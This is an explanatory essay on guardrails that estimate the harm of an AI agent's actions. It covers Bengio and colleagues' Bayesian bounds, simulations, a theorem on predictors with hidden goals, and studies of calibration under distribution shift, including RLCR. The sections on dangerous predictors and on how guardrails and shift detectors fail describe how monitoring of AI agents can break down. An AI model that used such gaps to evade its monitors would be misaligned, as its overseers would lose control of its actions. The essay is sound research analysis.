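| Delete the project folder | 0.1%, 5%, 80% | 1.3%, allow | 5%, block | 80%, block |
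| Reformat a disk | 1.5%, 1.5%, 100% | 2.5%, block | 1.5%, allow | 100%, block |

In the last row, the supposedly cautious rule with α = 0.05 allows an action that the plain average blocks, because it leaves out the "broken" theory, which adds one percentage point to the average. The rule for independent data also leaves out this theory and allows the action, since 0.90 × 1.5% is more than 0.01 × 100%. A designer could avoid this by blocking whenever either the average or the bound exceeds the threshold.

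### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated game small enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly. The agent chooses among ten actions, each with ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An action's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all have the same prior weight.

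If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the limit at about the average reward of the best action in a typical game, so the actions with the highest expected reward are also the most dangerous. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps, or when the guardrail rejects all ten actions. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes at various thresholds, with four guardrails.

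| Harm probability that the guardrail uses | Result |
|---|---|
| From the true theory, which no real system could know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Posterior average | No deaths at low thresholds; frequent deaths at higher ones, generally with less reward than the true theory gives |
| Rule for independent data | About as conservative as the α rule with a small α |
| α rule, α near 0 | Few deaths but little reward, even at higher thresholds |
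| α rule, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| α rule, α near 1 | Frequent deaths; more reward up to a point, but less once early deaths cut episodes short |

Even a guardrail that uses the true theory fails at a 10% threshold, because the risks of up to 25 actions add up. More importantly, no setting of α clearly beat the average. Small values of α prevented deaths mostly by stopping the agent from acting at all.

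The theorem probably also didn't cover the useful values of α. The true list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test, the agent acted at random with no guardrail and no explosions, and the researchers counted how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem requires. But when the true risk was 50%, the bound was usually too low if α was large. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, although a guardrail most needs the bound to hold when the risk is high.

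### Does the truth have any weight?

In the game, the true theory was always one of the 1,024 considered, as the theorems require. Bengio and colleagues use coin tosses to show what can happen when it is not. An equivalent example for harm is to suppose that each action has a 50% chance of causing it, but the predictor considers only two theories, which put the chance at 10% and 90%. Each harmful action multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% theory by nine, and each harmless action divides them by nine. The odds depend only on which outcome has been more common and by how much, so they swing back and forth for ever. After 100 actions, there is about a 38% chance that harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by at least four. The odds are then at least 6,561 to 1 in favour of the 10% theory, so the guardrail discards the 90% theory even with α = 0.005 and gives 10% as the upper bound on a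 50% risk.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the 2025 paper, calls the theorems genuine but objects that the guarantee disappears entirely if the true theory is missing. To rule that out, someone would have to check that the system's picture of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible. The post argues that this restates the safety problem the bound was meant to solve.

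The paper offers a partial fallback for independent data. If the true theory is missing from the list, the posterior concentrates on the theories that come closest to it overall. But a theory can describe ordinary file operations almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the one command that destroys a disk, so the objection that the true theory may be missing still stands. Bengio's 2024 post suggests using computer programs of any length as theories and giving a program of L bits a prior weight of about 2⁻ᴸ. The list then includes every process a computer could simulate, and nobody has to check which one is true. But the true theory's prior weight would be tiny, which may be the better objection. A true theory of 1,000 bits would start at about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be smaller still.

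### The price of keeping every theory

Such a small α makes the guardrail over-cautious. Suppose the true theory takes L bits to write down, and a rival theory copies it but adds that deleting a particular folder will destroy everything. If the addition takes k bits, the rival's weight stays at 2⁻ᵏ times the true theory's weight for as long as nobody deletes the folder. The guarantee requires α to be below δ × 2⁻ᴸ, so the guardrail can drop the rival only if k is larger than roughly L + log₂(1/δ). It must therefore keep every rival whose added disaster takes fewer bits to describe than the true theory, and nearly every new action would have such a rival.

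More data about other actions don't help, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a dataset of any size can fail to rule out simple theories that wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. Each demonstration would be evidence against the theories that predicted disaster, but the mentor could provide this evidence only for actions they were willing to take. The designer can also raise α, but this gives up the guarantee.

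The guardrail's over-caution also makes its bound uncalibrated, which is deliberate. If the posterior weights are right, actions like the deletion cause harm 1.3% of the time, but their bound is 80%, so the bound is unsuitable for calculating expected costs. If blocking a safe action costs $50 and allowing a harmful one costs $2,450, the threshold for blocking is 2%. Allowing the deletion then has an expected cost of about $33, compared with about $49 for blocking it. For separate, repairable harms, the posterior average is the better guide as long as its weights can be trusted. The pessimistic bound makes sense where the weights are doubtful, or where one mistaken theory could cause irreversible harm.

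### Can anyone compute it?

The theorems also require the set of theories to be *countable*, meaning that the theories can be listed one by one. The result for independent data relies on Joseph Doob's theorem, which guarantees convergence for almost every truth drawn from the prior. If every theory in the list has some weight, the guarantee covers all of them. But if the theories are all possible rates of harm between 0 and 1, each exact rate has zero weight, and exceptions are possible. The forum post lists the countability requirement as a gap, but it is probably the least troublesome one. Computer programs are countable, and statisticians have proved that the posterior gathers around the truth for many well-behaved continuous families.

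Calculating the posterior is much harder. Outside small games, a neural network has to approximate it, and Bengio distinguishes three ways this can go wrong. The network may have the right theories but give them slightly wrong probabilities, which further training can correct. It may include a theory that the evidence doesn't support, which makes the guardrail too cautious. Or it may miss a theory that the evidence supports, which can make the guardrail confidently wrong. Missing theories are hard to find because developers check the network by sampling theories from it, and the missing ones never appear. Even with perfect sampling, a theory with a weight of 0.5% is absent from 100 samples about 61% of the time. Bengio proposes searching beyond the theories the network generates, and having the AI read the scientific literature so that it misses only theories that humans have also missed.

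The 2025 paper adds that approximating the set I(α) is much harder than approximating the posterior. When co-author Matt MacDermott introduced the work of Bengio and colleagues on a forum, he expected readers to object that obtaining such a Bayesian system is the hard part. He agreed, and described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different problem: a system that never acts cannot learn which causal theory is correct. For example, servers whose owners check the backups may lose less data because of the checks, or because careful owners both check backups and lose less data for other reasons. A commenter replied that causes usually come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's author answered that relying on such descriptions produces an index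 of human knowledge, not a scientist. The cautious bound can still be used without knowing which theory is correct, because it keeps both and uses the one under which harm is more likely. As a result, the guardrail again blocks more actions than it needs to.

### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

The 2025 bounds take the posterior as given. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and colleagues study how likely training is to produce a network that only approximates the posterior and whose combined errors make it dangerous. They call a predictor *dangerous* if running it behind its own guardrail over a whole deployment raises the log-odds of the harm event, relative to a system that never answers, by more than a limit the designer sets.

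The theorem sorts predictors into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same score on the training objective, and states that at every step of training

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training, predictors have random internal settings, and some fraction of the predictors in each loss band is dangerous. *R_shell* is the largest of these fractions. *C_bad* is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction in any band.

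Suppose there are only two bands. In the first, one random predictor in a million is dangerous, and training makes that fraction ten times larger. In the second, one in a billion is dangerous, and training makes that fraction a thousand times larger. R_shell is then one in a million and C_bad is 1,000, so the theorem gives an upper bound of one in a thousand on the chance of a dangerous predictor. The real chance is at most one in 100,000. The theorem's bound is looser because it multiplies the first band's fraction by the second band's increase. An appendix gives a sharper version that treats each band separately.

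The proof applies the two limits within each band and averages over the bands, so the result depends on how small the two quantities are. Nobody can calculate either directly.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many errors that fit together. Bengio argued similarly in a talk that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The 2026 paper gives an idealised calculation in which a predictor's errors are spread at random over 10,000 questions, and a harmful plan needs at least 10% of the total squared error to fall on 100 particular questions. Those questions would receive 1% on average, and by the paper's formula the chance that they receive at least 10% is below 10⁻³¹³.

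The case for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariance. If training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that training does respond to. Bengio and colleagues expect the size of this accidental effect to depend on the 100 critical questions, not on all 10,000. Even if training made the dangerous fraction e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times larger, the fraction would still be below 10⁻²⁷⁰ in the idealised case.

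These numbers depend on the assumption that each of a predictor's answers can vary freely. As with the mental-health chatbot, the errors may instead occur together, because a single hidden goal could produce all 100 critical errors. The paper argues that such a pattern must still be rare within its loss band, whatever causes it. But how rare depends on how networks behave, which we can't determine by counting questions. The sharper version of the theorem includes a correction for how far random networks depart from the idealised picture, but the paper doesn't estimate this correction for any real network.

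The paper suggests that the correction could be favourable, because new networks can start with answers near 50% and a harm is missed only when the estimate is low. This reasoning would hold for a guardrail that blocks whenever the estimated risk is high. But the paper's own guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent. If a predictor gives 50% for both, the estimated added risk is zero and the guardrail does not withhold the answer.

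The idealised calculation also fails if training barely penalises the harmful errors, which could easily happen with rare situations because they contribute little to the total score. The paper therefore requires training to give questions about harm a minimum share of the weight. It also proposes trying to refute the theory by training many predictors, searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands, and checking whether they are common. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, though finding none would leave the question open.

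### What the 2026 theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by the posterior rather than by what really happens. In the earlier example of the new type of database, the true risk of a deletion command is 20%, but the evidence supports only 1%. A network that answers 1% matches the posterior perfectly, so the theorem counts no error, and a guardrail with a 2% threshold lets the command through. The 2026 guardrail of Bengio and colleagues uses the predictor's single estimate instead of searching for the most pessimistic plausible theory, so it lacks the protection that the 2025 rule would give.

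For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler argument. If the network converges to the posterior, and the posterior's own guardrail is safe over the whole deployment, then the system becomes safe in the limit. That makes convergence essential, and the paper's Assumption 4.13 takes it for granted. Let Qₜ be the network after t steps of training and Pₙ the posterior. The assumption is that there are margins δₜ, shrinking to zero, such that

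the share of questions met in use with |Qₜ − Pₙ| > δₜ shrinks to zero as t grows

The 2026 paper's claims about accuracy and epistemic caution assume that a network that is accurate on its training questions stays accurate on the questions "met in use". The paper therefore does not show that calibration carries over to new situations. Its theorem about dangerous predictors does not need this assumption.

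The paper argues that its approach turns this problem of generalisation into one of computing power. This is partly right, because the posterior defines an answer to every question, even about actions nobody has taken. A developer could in principle train the network on unfamiliar questions without observing any outcomes. But checking whether the training had worked would require comparing the network's answers with exact posterior probabilities, which are feasible to calculate only for problems about as simple as the exploding bandit.

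## When can calibration be expected to survive a change of situation?

Bengio and colleagues assume that a predictor that is accurate in training stays accurate in use, but this depends on what has changed. If the only change is that harm has become more common, applying one correction to every estimate is enough. If there are new kinds of action, calibration requires data on similar actions. If the relation between actions and harm has changed, calibration may be impossible until new outcomes are observed.

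### When harm becomes more common

Suppose attackers send an agent many more of the same malicious requests, and harm rises from 1% to 10% of its actions. Harmful actions look the same as before, and so do harmless ones. Write x for everything the predictor sees, H for harm and π for the old rate of harm. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

P(H | x) / P(no H | x) = [ P(x | H) / P(x | no H) ] × π/(1 − π)

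The ratio in square brackets depends only on how harmful and harmless actions look, so it hasn't changed. Replacing π with the new rate π′ multiplies the odds of every action by the same factor, and the old estimate p becomes p′, where

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π))

Here the overall odds of harm rise from 1/99 to 1/9, a factor of 11. A prediction of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 2.75, so the corrected prediction is about 73%. A prediction of 0.5% becomes 5.2%. A guardrail that kept its old estimates and a 0.5% threshold would allow actions about ten times as risky as its designers intended.

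The correction requires the new rate of harm, which operators rarely know at once but can sometimes work out from the ratings alone. Forecaster A gave a 30% rating to 200 of its thousand actions, and that group contained 79% of the harmful actions and 15% of the harmless ones. If 40% of all actions now get that rating, and harmful and harmless actions each look as they did before, the new rate π′ must satisfy 0.79π′ + 0.15(1 − π′) = 0.40, which gives 39%. For predictors with many different ratings, the Saerens–Latinne–Decaestecker method, which Roitman lists, starts from a guessed rate, corrects the ratings, averages them to get a better guess, and repeats.

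But the group could also have grown because the agent moved to riskier work, with each action exactly as risky as before.

| What changed | Risk of actions rated 2% | Risk of actions rated 30% | Overall rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's mix of work | 2% | 30% | 13% |
| The base rate of harm | 14% | 77% | 39% |

The ratings are the same in both rows, so no calculation based on them alone can show which row is correct. About twenty observed outcomes from the group rated 30% would usually be enough to tell, because six harms would be typical if one row is correct and fifteen if the other is.

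A harm predictor can meet the condition for this correction when an existing attack becomes more frequent, but not when attackers change their methods, because harmful actions then look different.

### When the actions are new

A predictor that has the right risk for every action needs no correction when the agent's mix of work changes. Calibration can fail after such a change when one rating covers actions with different risks. For example, A's 2% rating covered 400 file edits, which caused one harm, and 400 form submissions, which caused 15.

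*Reweighting* corrects such a rating by counting each old record in proportion to how much more common its kind has become:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) expresses this ratio in terms of the probability that a record with features x comes from the new situation. A developer can therefore estimate the ratio with a classifier that separates old records from new ones, without observing any new outcomes. If the new work is 10% edits and 90% submissions, each edit gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each submission a weight of 1.8. The weighted rate of harm is (1 × 0.2 + 15 × 1.8)/800 = 3.4%, which is correct for the new mix.

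Reweighting is unreliable for kinds of action that are rare in the old data. Suppose a fifth of the agent's new actions reformat disks, but only one of 1,000 old records does. That record gets a weight of 200, and the estimated risk of reformatting is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that one action caused harm. Estimates from the weighted dataset are only about as precise as estimates from 25 equally weighted records. *Doubly robust estimators for generalizing treatment effects on survival outcomes* describes the same instability when medical researchers apply trial results to kinds of patients who rarely took part.

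If no old record involves reformatting, the ratio requires division by zero, and no weight can supply the missing outcomes. Assuming that the relation to harm is unchanged doesn't help either, because nobody has observed that relation for reformatting. Agents often receive new tools, so this problem will be common.

### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose a company installs a storage tool with a "compact" command that nobody has ever run. Consider two possible worlds that are identical, including every record made so far, except that the command destroys needed data 1% of the time in one and 60% of the time in the other.

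A predictor trained on those records receives the same information in both worlds, so it gives the same report in both. No report is calibrated in both, because the command destroys data 1% of the time in the safe world and 60% of the time in the dangerous one. The report with the smallest worst-case error is 30.5%, which is off by 29.5 percentage points in either world. Choosing the report at random doesn't help, because the true rate is still 1% or 60% whichever figure comes up. A larger network doesn't help either, and more records of other commands help only if they are evidence about which world is real.

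The same argument applies when the relation between action and harm changes without any visible sign, for example when a police department switches off its spam filter. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) point out more generally in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that if this relation differs between situations, no single predictor can be optimal in all of them.

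In LawZero's answer, Bengio and colleagues assume that every future event follows a causal mechanism that has already governed some past event, much as the laws of physics are the same tomorrow as today. This premise is useful in the police case because a spam filter still has the same effect on a false tip, and the only change is whether the filter is on. The relation that seemed to change stays the same once the filter's setting is included as an input. A predictor that receives this input, and has learned from other websites what filters do, can estimate the risk of an unfiltered tip.

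However, both storage worlds satisfy the premise, because the tool's code stays the same in each. The predictor still has to find out which mechanism the code contains. Bengio and colleagues also require that the growing dataset eventually reveal everything about the causal structure that observable events could reveal, but a guardrail has to work with the data available now.

They also expect a neural network's direct answers to be brittle in unfamiliar situations, so their predictor can instead average over explicit explanations that the Explainer proposes. This could help a lot when an explanation connects the new command to known ones. For example, if the tool's manual mentions that compacting rewrites files in place, records of other programs that rewrite files in place become relevant. The predictor would then have evidence about which world is real, so the two-worlds argument would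 no longer fully apply.

### What a Bayesian can still claim

A Bayesian predictor that weights the two worlds equally gives 30.5% for the compact command. Like the 1.3% average for deleting the project folder, that figure can be calibrated across many companies but wrong at each one.

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved in 1982 that a forecaster with consistent probabilities must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Someone then picks a test set of forecasts by any rule that uses only information available beforehand, such as "all forecasts near 20%" or "all forecasts made just after a harm". If the set keeps growing, the forecaster gives probability one to

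(share of events in the set that happen) − (average forecast in the set) → 0

Given everything that came before, the expected difference between each outcome and its forecast is zero under the forecaster's own probabilities. The proof relies on this, because such differences average out even when the events depend on one another.

But the forecaster's certainty does not guarantee calibration. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is also consistent. That person also fully expects to be calibrated.

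Dawid found the theorem troubling. Suppose a consistent forecaster has rated a set of events at 50%, and 80% of them have happened so far. The forecaster must treat this as bad luck and keep expecting 50% in future. Dawid thought the problem would be harmless for a statistical system, because people would modify or discard the system once its predictions clearly failed. A harm predictor is such a system, so its operators should test it against outcomes, however confident its predictions are.

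*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that every Bayesian forecaster is miscalibrated in some possible world. In the paper's example, restated for harm, 70% of the actions that the forecaster gives a 20% chance of causing harm do cause harm, but only 20% of those it gives an 80% chance do. Calibration in the actual world therefore requires an assumption about that world. According to Dawid, it is enough under mild conditions to assume that the prior covers the true process and that the data can identify it.

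Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that a Bayesian forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if it considers them independent. The 25 deletions that relied on one backup system aren't independent, because the predictor gives each a 10% chance of destroying data but knows that either all of them will or none will. A guardrail that blocks a whole class of actions also gets no feedback on whether they would have caused harm.

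### Calibration in many settings at once

Requiring calibration in many different settings during training makes it more likely to carry over to new ones. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients whom a classifier rates 90% likely to be ill. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on something that varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

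A predictor that is calibrated in each of several settings, or *domains*, is also calibrated in any mixture of them. For other domains, Wald and colleagues prove a result about linear classifiers with normally distributed features. Suppose the relation between d of the features and the outcome varies between domains. A classifier that is calibrated in more than 2d sufficiently varied domains must ignore those features, and it stays calibrated in every domain of the same type. With ten such features, this takes at least 21 domains.

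For a harm predictor, each domain could be a company. The word "test" in a folder's name may be a good sign of safety at one company and mean nothing at another, and checking calibration separately for each company could reveal that the predictor relies on it. But the theorem assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the domain affects the outcome only through the features. Harm prediction often violates this, because the same command in the same visible context may be safe at a company with working backups and disastrous at one without them. The theorem also doesn't cover large neural networks, although training or adjusting models for calibration across domains improved their performance on unseen domains in four real-world datasets.

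*Multicalibration* requires a predictor to be calibrated within many overlapping groups, such as form submissions, actions on customer data and actions taken at night. Wu and colleagues write the condition as

E[ (Y − f(X)) h(X) | f(X) ] = 0, for every h in a chosen set

where f(X) is the rating, Y is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and h(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The procedure that Ye and Li study searches for the group where the ratings are most wrong, adjusts them there, and repeats until no error exceeds a tolerance α. Given enough outcomes, it would split A's 2% rating into 0.25% for edits and 3.75% for submissions. Good overall accuracy is no substitute for this. In Ye and Li's simulation, a flexible model often had a lower overall error than a simple linear one but larger errors within subgroups.

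The function h can also be a weight, which connects multicalibration to reweighting. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the predictor stays calibrated after a shift if the chosen set of functions includes w(x), the ratio of the probability of x in the new situation to its probability in the old one. Nobody has to know beforehand which of the covered shifts will happen.

The guarantee is weaker when the new situation covers only a small part of the old data. If the new work consists of a single group, the average rating in that group can be wrong by up to α divided by the group's share of the old data. Suppose α is 0.1 percentage points and form submissions made up 5% of the training actions. For an agent that only submits forms, the average rating could be wrong by 2 points, which is far too much for a 0.5% threshold. Reducing this error to 0.1 points requires an α 20 times smaller,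 which takes roughly 400 times as many outcomes by Ye and Li's formula.

A developer could meet these conditions for common tools and tasks. But the conditions give no protection for the compact command, because a group with no training examples passes the test whatever its ratings are. The guarantee also assumes that the relation to harm is unchanged. Wu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting h depend on the outcome as well as the input. In every listed situation, the resulting predictor does nearly as well as any relabelling of its ratings could. But developers must list the possible changes in advance, and if the list is too broad, there may be no predictor that satisfies all the conditions.

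### Learning from outcomes as they arrive

A forecaster that gets feedback after every forecast can be calibrated even if the relation between actions and harm changes every day. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster's method uses no randomness, the opponent can make it miscalibrated by causing harm whenever the forecast is below 50% and preventing it otherwise. Choosing the forecast at random, for instance between 49% and 51%, stops this strategy because the opponent can't know which forecast to defeat. Foster and Vohra proved that the forecaster can then bring its stated probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as it likes.

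Reaching calibration takes many outcomes. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the lowest error achievable in general after T forecasts is proportional to 1/√T, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many outcomes. The guarantee also doesn't make the forecasts informative. If it rains every second day, forecasting 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, as Foster and Hart (2023) point out.

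A guardrail could use this method for frequent, minor and quickly discovered harms, but it would correct an underestimate only after harm had happened. If switching off the spam filter raises the risk of a false tip reaching a detective from 1% to 40%, ten more tips will reveal the change, but about four false ones will have reached the detective by then. Nobody would accept repeated harm as a way to correct the estimate if the harm were the destruction of a company's only records. Adjusting a deployed predictor in this way would also violate LawZero's requirement of consequence-invariance.

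### Comparing a new action with past harms

*Conformal prediction* guarantees a limit on how often a method makes mistakes, even if the predictor's ratings are badly calibrated. Suppose an operator has records of 99 harmful actions that weren't used to train the predictor, and the guardrail blocks every action rated at least as high as the lowest-rated of the 99. If the next harmful action is *exchangeable* with those 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, it has at most a 1% chance of being rated lowest and slipping through. This holds even if the ratings are poor, but the guardrail then blocks more harmless actions.

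The guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions, but the risk that an allowed action is harmful also depends on how common harmful actions are. If the guardrail allows half of all harmless actions, that risk is about 0.02% when 1% of proposed actions are harmful, and about 0.2% when 10% are.

Both requirements are hard to meet when predicting harm. Limiting misses to one in 10,000 requires 9,999 recorded harms. The next harm is often not exchangeable with the old ones, because it comes from a new tool, a new agent or an attacker who has learned what the guardrail blocks. Versions of the method that allow for new inputs use the same weights w(x) as reweighting, so they fail in the same situations.

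### Noticing that a situation is new

When a predictor can't be expected to be calibrated, the guardrail can ignore its rating and refer the action to a person. That requires detecting that the situation is new. A detector that only compares new inputs with old ones will flag every difference, including ones that don't matter, such as a company's folders having French names.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a method meant to detect only the shifts that make a model's predictions worse. The paper calls these shifts "harmful", in a sense unrelated to harm events. CALD monitors *prior-fitted networks*, which are models trained on millions of synthetic datasets to approximate Bayesian predictions for tables of data.

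CALD needs a small set of familiar cases with known answers, called the anchor. Given a batch of new cases without answers, it briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay correct on the anchor while making predictions on the new batch that differ from its original ones. These goals conflict when the batch is familiar, so the network's error on the anchor stays high. If the batch is very different, the network can change its predictions there without changing those on the anchor, and the anchor error falls further. CALD raises an alarm when this error is unusually low compared with trial runs on familiar batches.

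Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or outperformed 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on benign ones. With 99 trial runs and a 5% alarm level, theory limits false alarms to 6% of familiar batches. This limit again requires exchangeability, and the settings must be fixed in advance. The main comparison used known shifted data to help choose one setting, so the limit doesn't cover those results. The theorem about detection applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it, although the mechanism behind the theorem appeared in nine of them.

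CALD would not be enough for an agent's guardrail, because it judges batches, while a single action can destroy a disk. It also uses only inputs, so it can't detect that a spam filter has been switched off if the inputs look the same. By the two-worlds argument, no detector could do so without outcomes or some other sign of the change.

Detection also produces false alarms. If a guardrail checked 200 familiar batches a day with a 6% false-alarm rate, it would refer about 12 of them to people unnecessarily. Bengio and colleagues recommend abstaining when the data only weakly establish what a statement means. Using the cautious bounds from their earlier work, a guardrail could instead act on the most pessimistic plausible theory.

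Running the new command on a copy of the data produces the missing outcomes, which neither response does, and a few runs can be enough to rule out a large risk. If the compact command destroys data 1% of the time, five runs have a 95% chance of all being harmless, but if it destroys data 60% of the time, that chance is only 1%. Small risks take many more runs to rule out, about 300 harmless ones for a 1% risk at 95% confidence.

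## Do language models stay calibrated on unfamiliar tasks?

Most tests of calibration under distribution shift use questions with known answers, because researchers can score thousands of them quickly. A language model answers each question and gives a probability that its answer is right. Researchers compare those probabilities with how often the model was right, first on the kind of question it was trained on and then on other kinds. These tests show how well learned probabilities stay calibrated in new situations, although they measure a model's confidence in its own answers rather than the probability of harm.

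### Early results, 2019 to 2022

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers of images, text and other data. As they distorted the images more, for instance by blurring them, accuracy and calibration both got steadily worse. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but helped much less under strong shift, when the test data differed greatly from the training data. Averaging several separately trained networks held up best. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling also only partly corrected language models' overconfidence under shift.

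Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. On new tasks, the predictions still partly separated the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, but they were often badly calibrated. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) similarly found that calibration gains on familiar questions didn't consistently carry over to code and factual questions. The gains came from separate assessor models and *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

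Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. After training on addition and subtraction, it stayed moderately calibrated on other problems, such as multiplication and division. For each question, it was trained to state its average accuracy on that type of problem. Later methods score every stated confidence against the outcome, so a model can learn to give different confidences for questions of the same type.

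### RLCR on familiar and new questions

*Beyond Binary Rewards*, which researchers at MIT released in July 2025, calls its method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model answers a question, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and states a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

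A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, a wrong answer at 80% earns −0.64, and a wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01.

The MIT team trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both necessary paragraphs, a third had one and a third had neither, so the model had to learn to notice missing information.

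For comparison, the team trained the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured this second model's confidence in several ways, including a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict which answers were right, a probe, and the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. The next table shows the results on HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs and on six other datasets.

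| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Six others: accuracy | Six others: ECE | Six others: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary RL, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RL, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary RL, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
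| Ordinary RL, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

RLCR was about as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning and far better calibrated. It had the lowest calibration error on the six new datasets, although its error there was seven times its error on HotpotQA. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration on the new datasets worse.

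*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that the ordinary reward causes this overconfidence. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, one 60% likely to be right and the other 40%. The model gets the highest average reward by always giving the first answer, so training pushes its probability of giving that answer towards 100%, although the answer is right only 60% of the time.

A model that matched RLCR's accuracy on each of the six datasets but stated 50% confidence in every answer would have an average ECE of 0.23 and a Brier score of 0.25. RLCR's average ECE is barely better, at 0.21. RLCR's Brier score is lower mostly because it tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, it gives the right one higher confidence about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. Every other method in the table has a worse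 Brier score than the model that always states 50%.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets.

| New dataset | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | Ordinary RL ECE | Separate classifier ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia, no paragraphs supplied) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| GPQA (expert-written science, multiple choice) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
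| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning, multiple choice) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

RLCR had a lower average ECE than the separate classifier only because of SimpleQA. On the other five datasets, the classifier averaged 0.16 and RLCR averaged 0.18. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it always stated high confidence and about 90% of its answers there happened to be right.

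The MIT team trained a second classifier on the same answers, using the Brier score instead of the log score. On HotpotQA the two were almost equally well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.07 for the log-score classifier and 0.09 for the Brier-score one. On SimpleQA, however, the log-score classifier had an ECE of 0.64 and the Brier-score one 0.06. On GSM8K the log-score classifier had the lower ECE, 0.07 compared with 0.63. A developer who had tested both only on HotpotQA could not have told which to trust on either new dataset.

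### Confidence hardly follows difficulty

RLCR's calibration error was smallest on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to that on HotpotQA, and largest on datasets with much easier or much harder questions. If RLCR was mostly overconfident or mostly underconfident within each dataset, as the Brier scores suggest, the published figures imply an average confidence of about 46% on SimpleQA, where accuracy was 12%, and about 61% on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was 91%.

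A second RLCR model, trained on 15,000 maths problems, did worse. By the same estimate, it was more confident on SimpleQA, where 12% of its answers were right, than on CommonsenseQA, where 90% were right (average confidence was about 66% and 56%, respectively).

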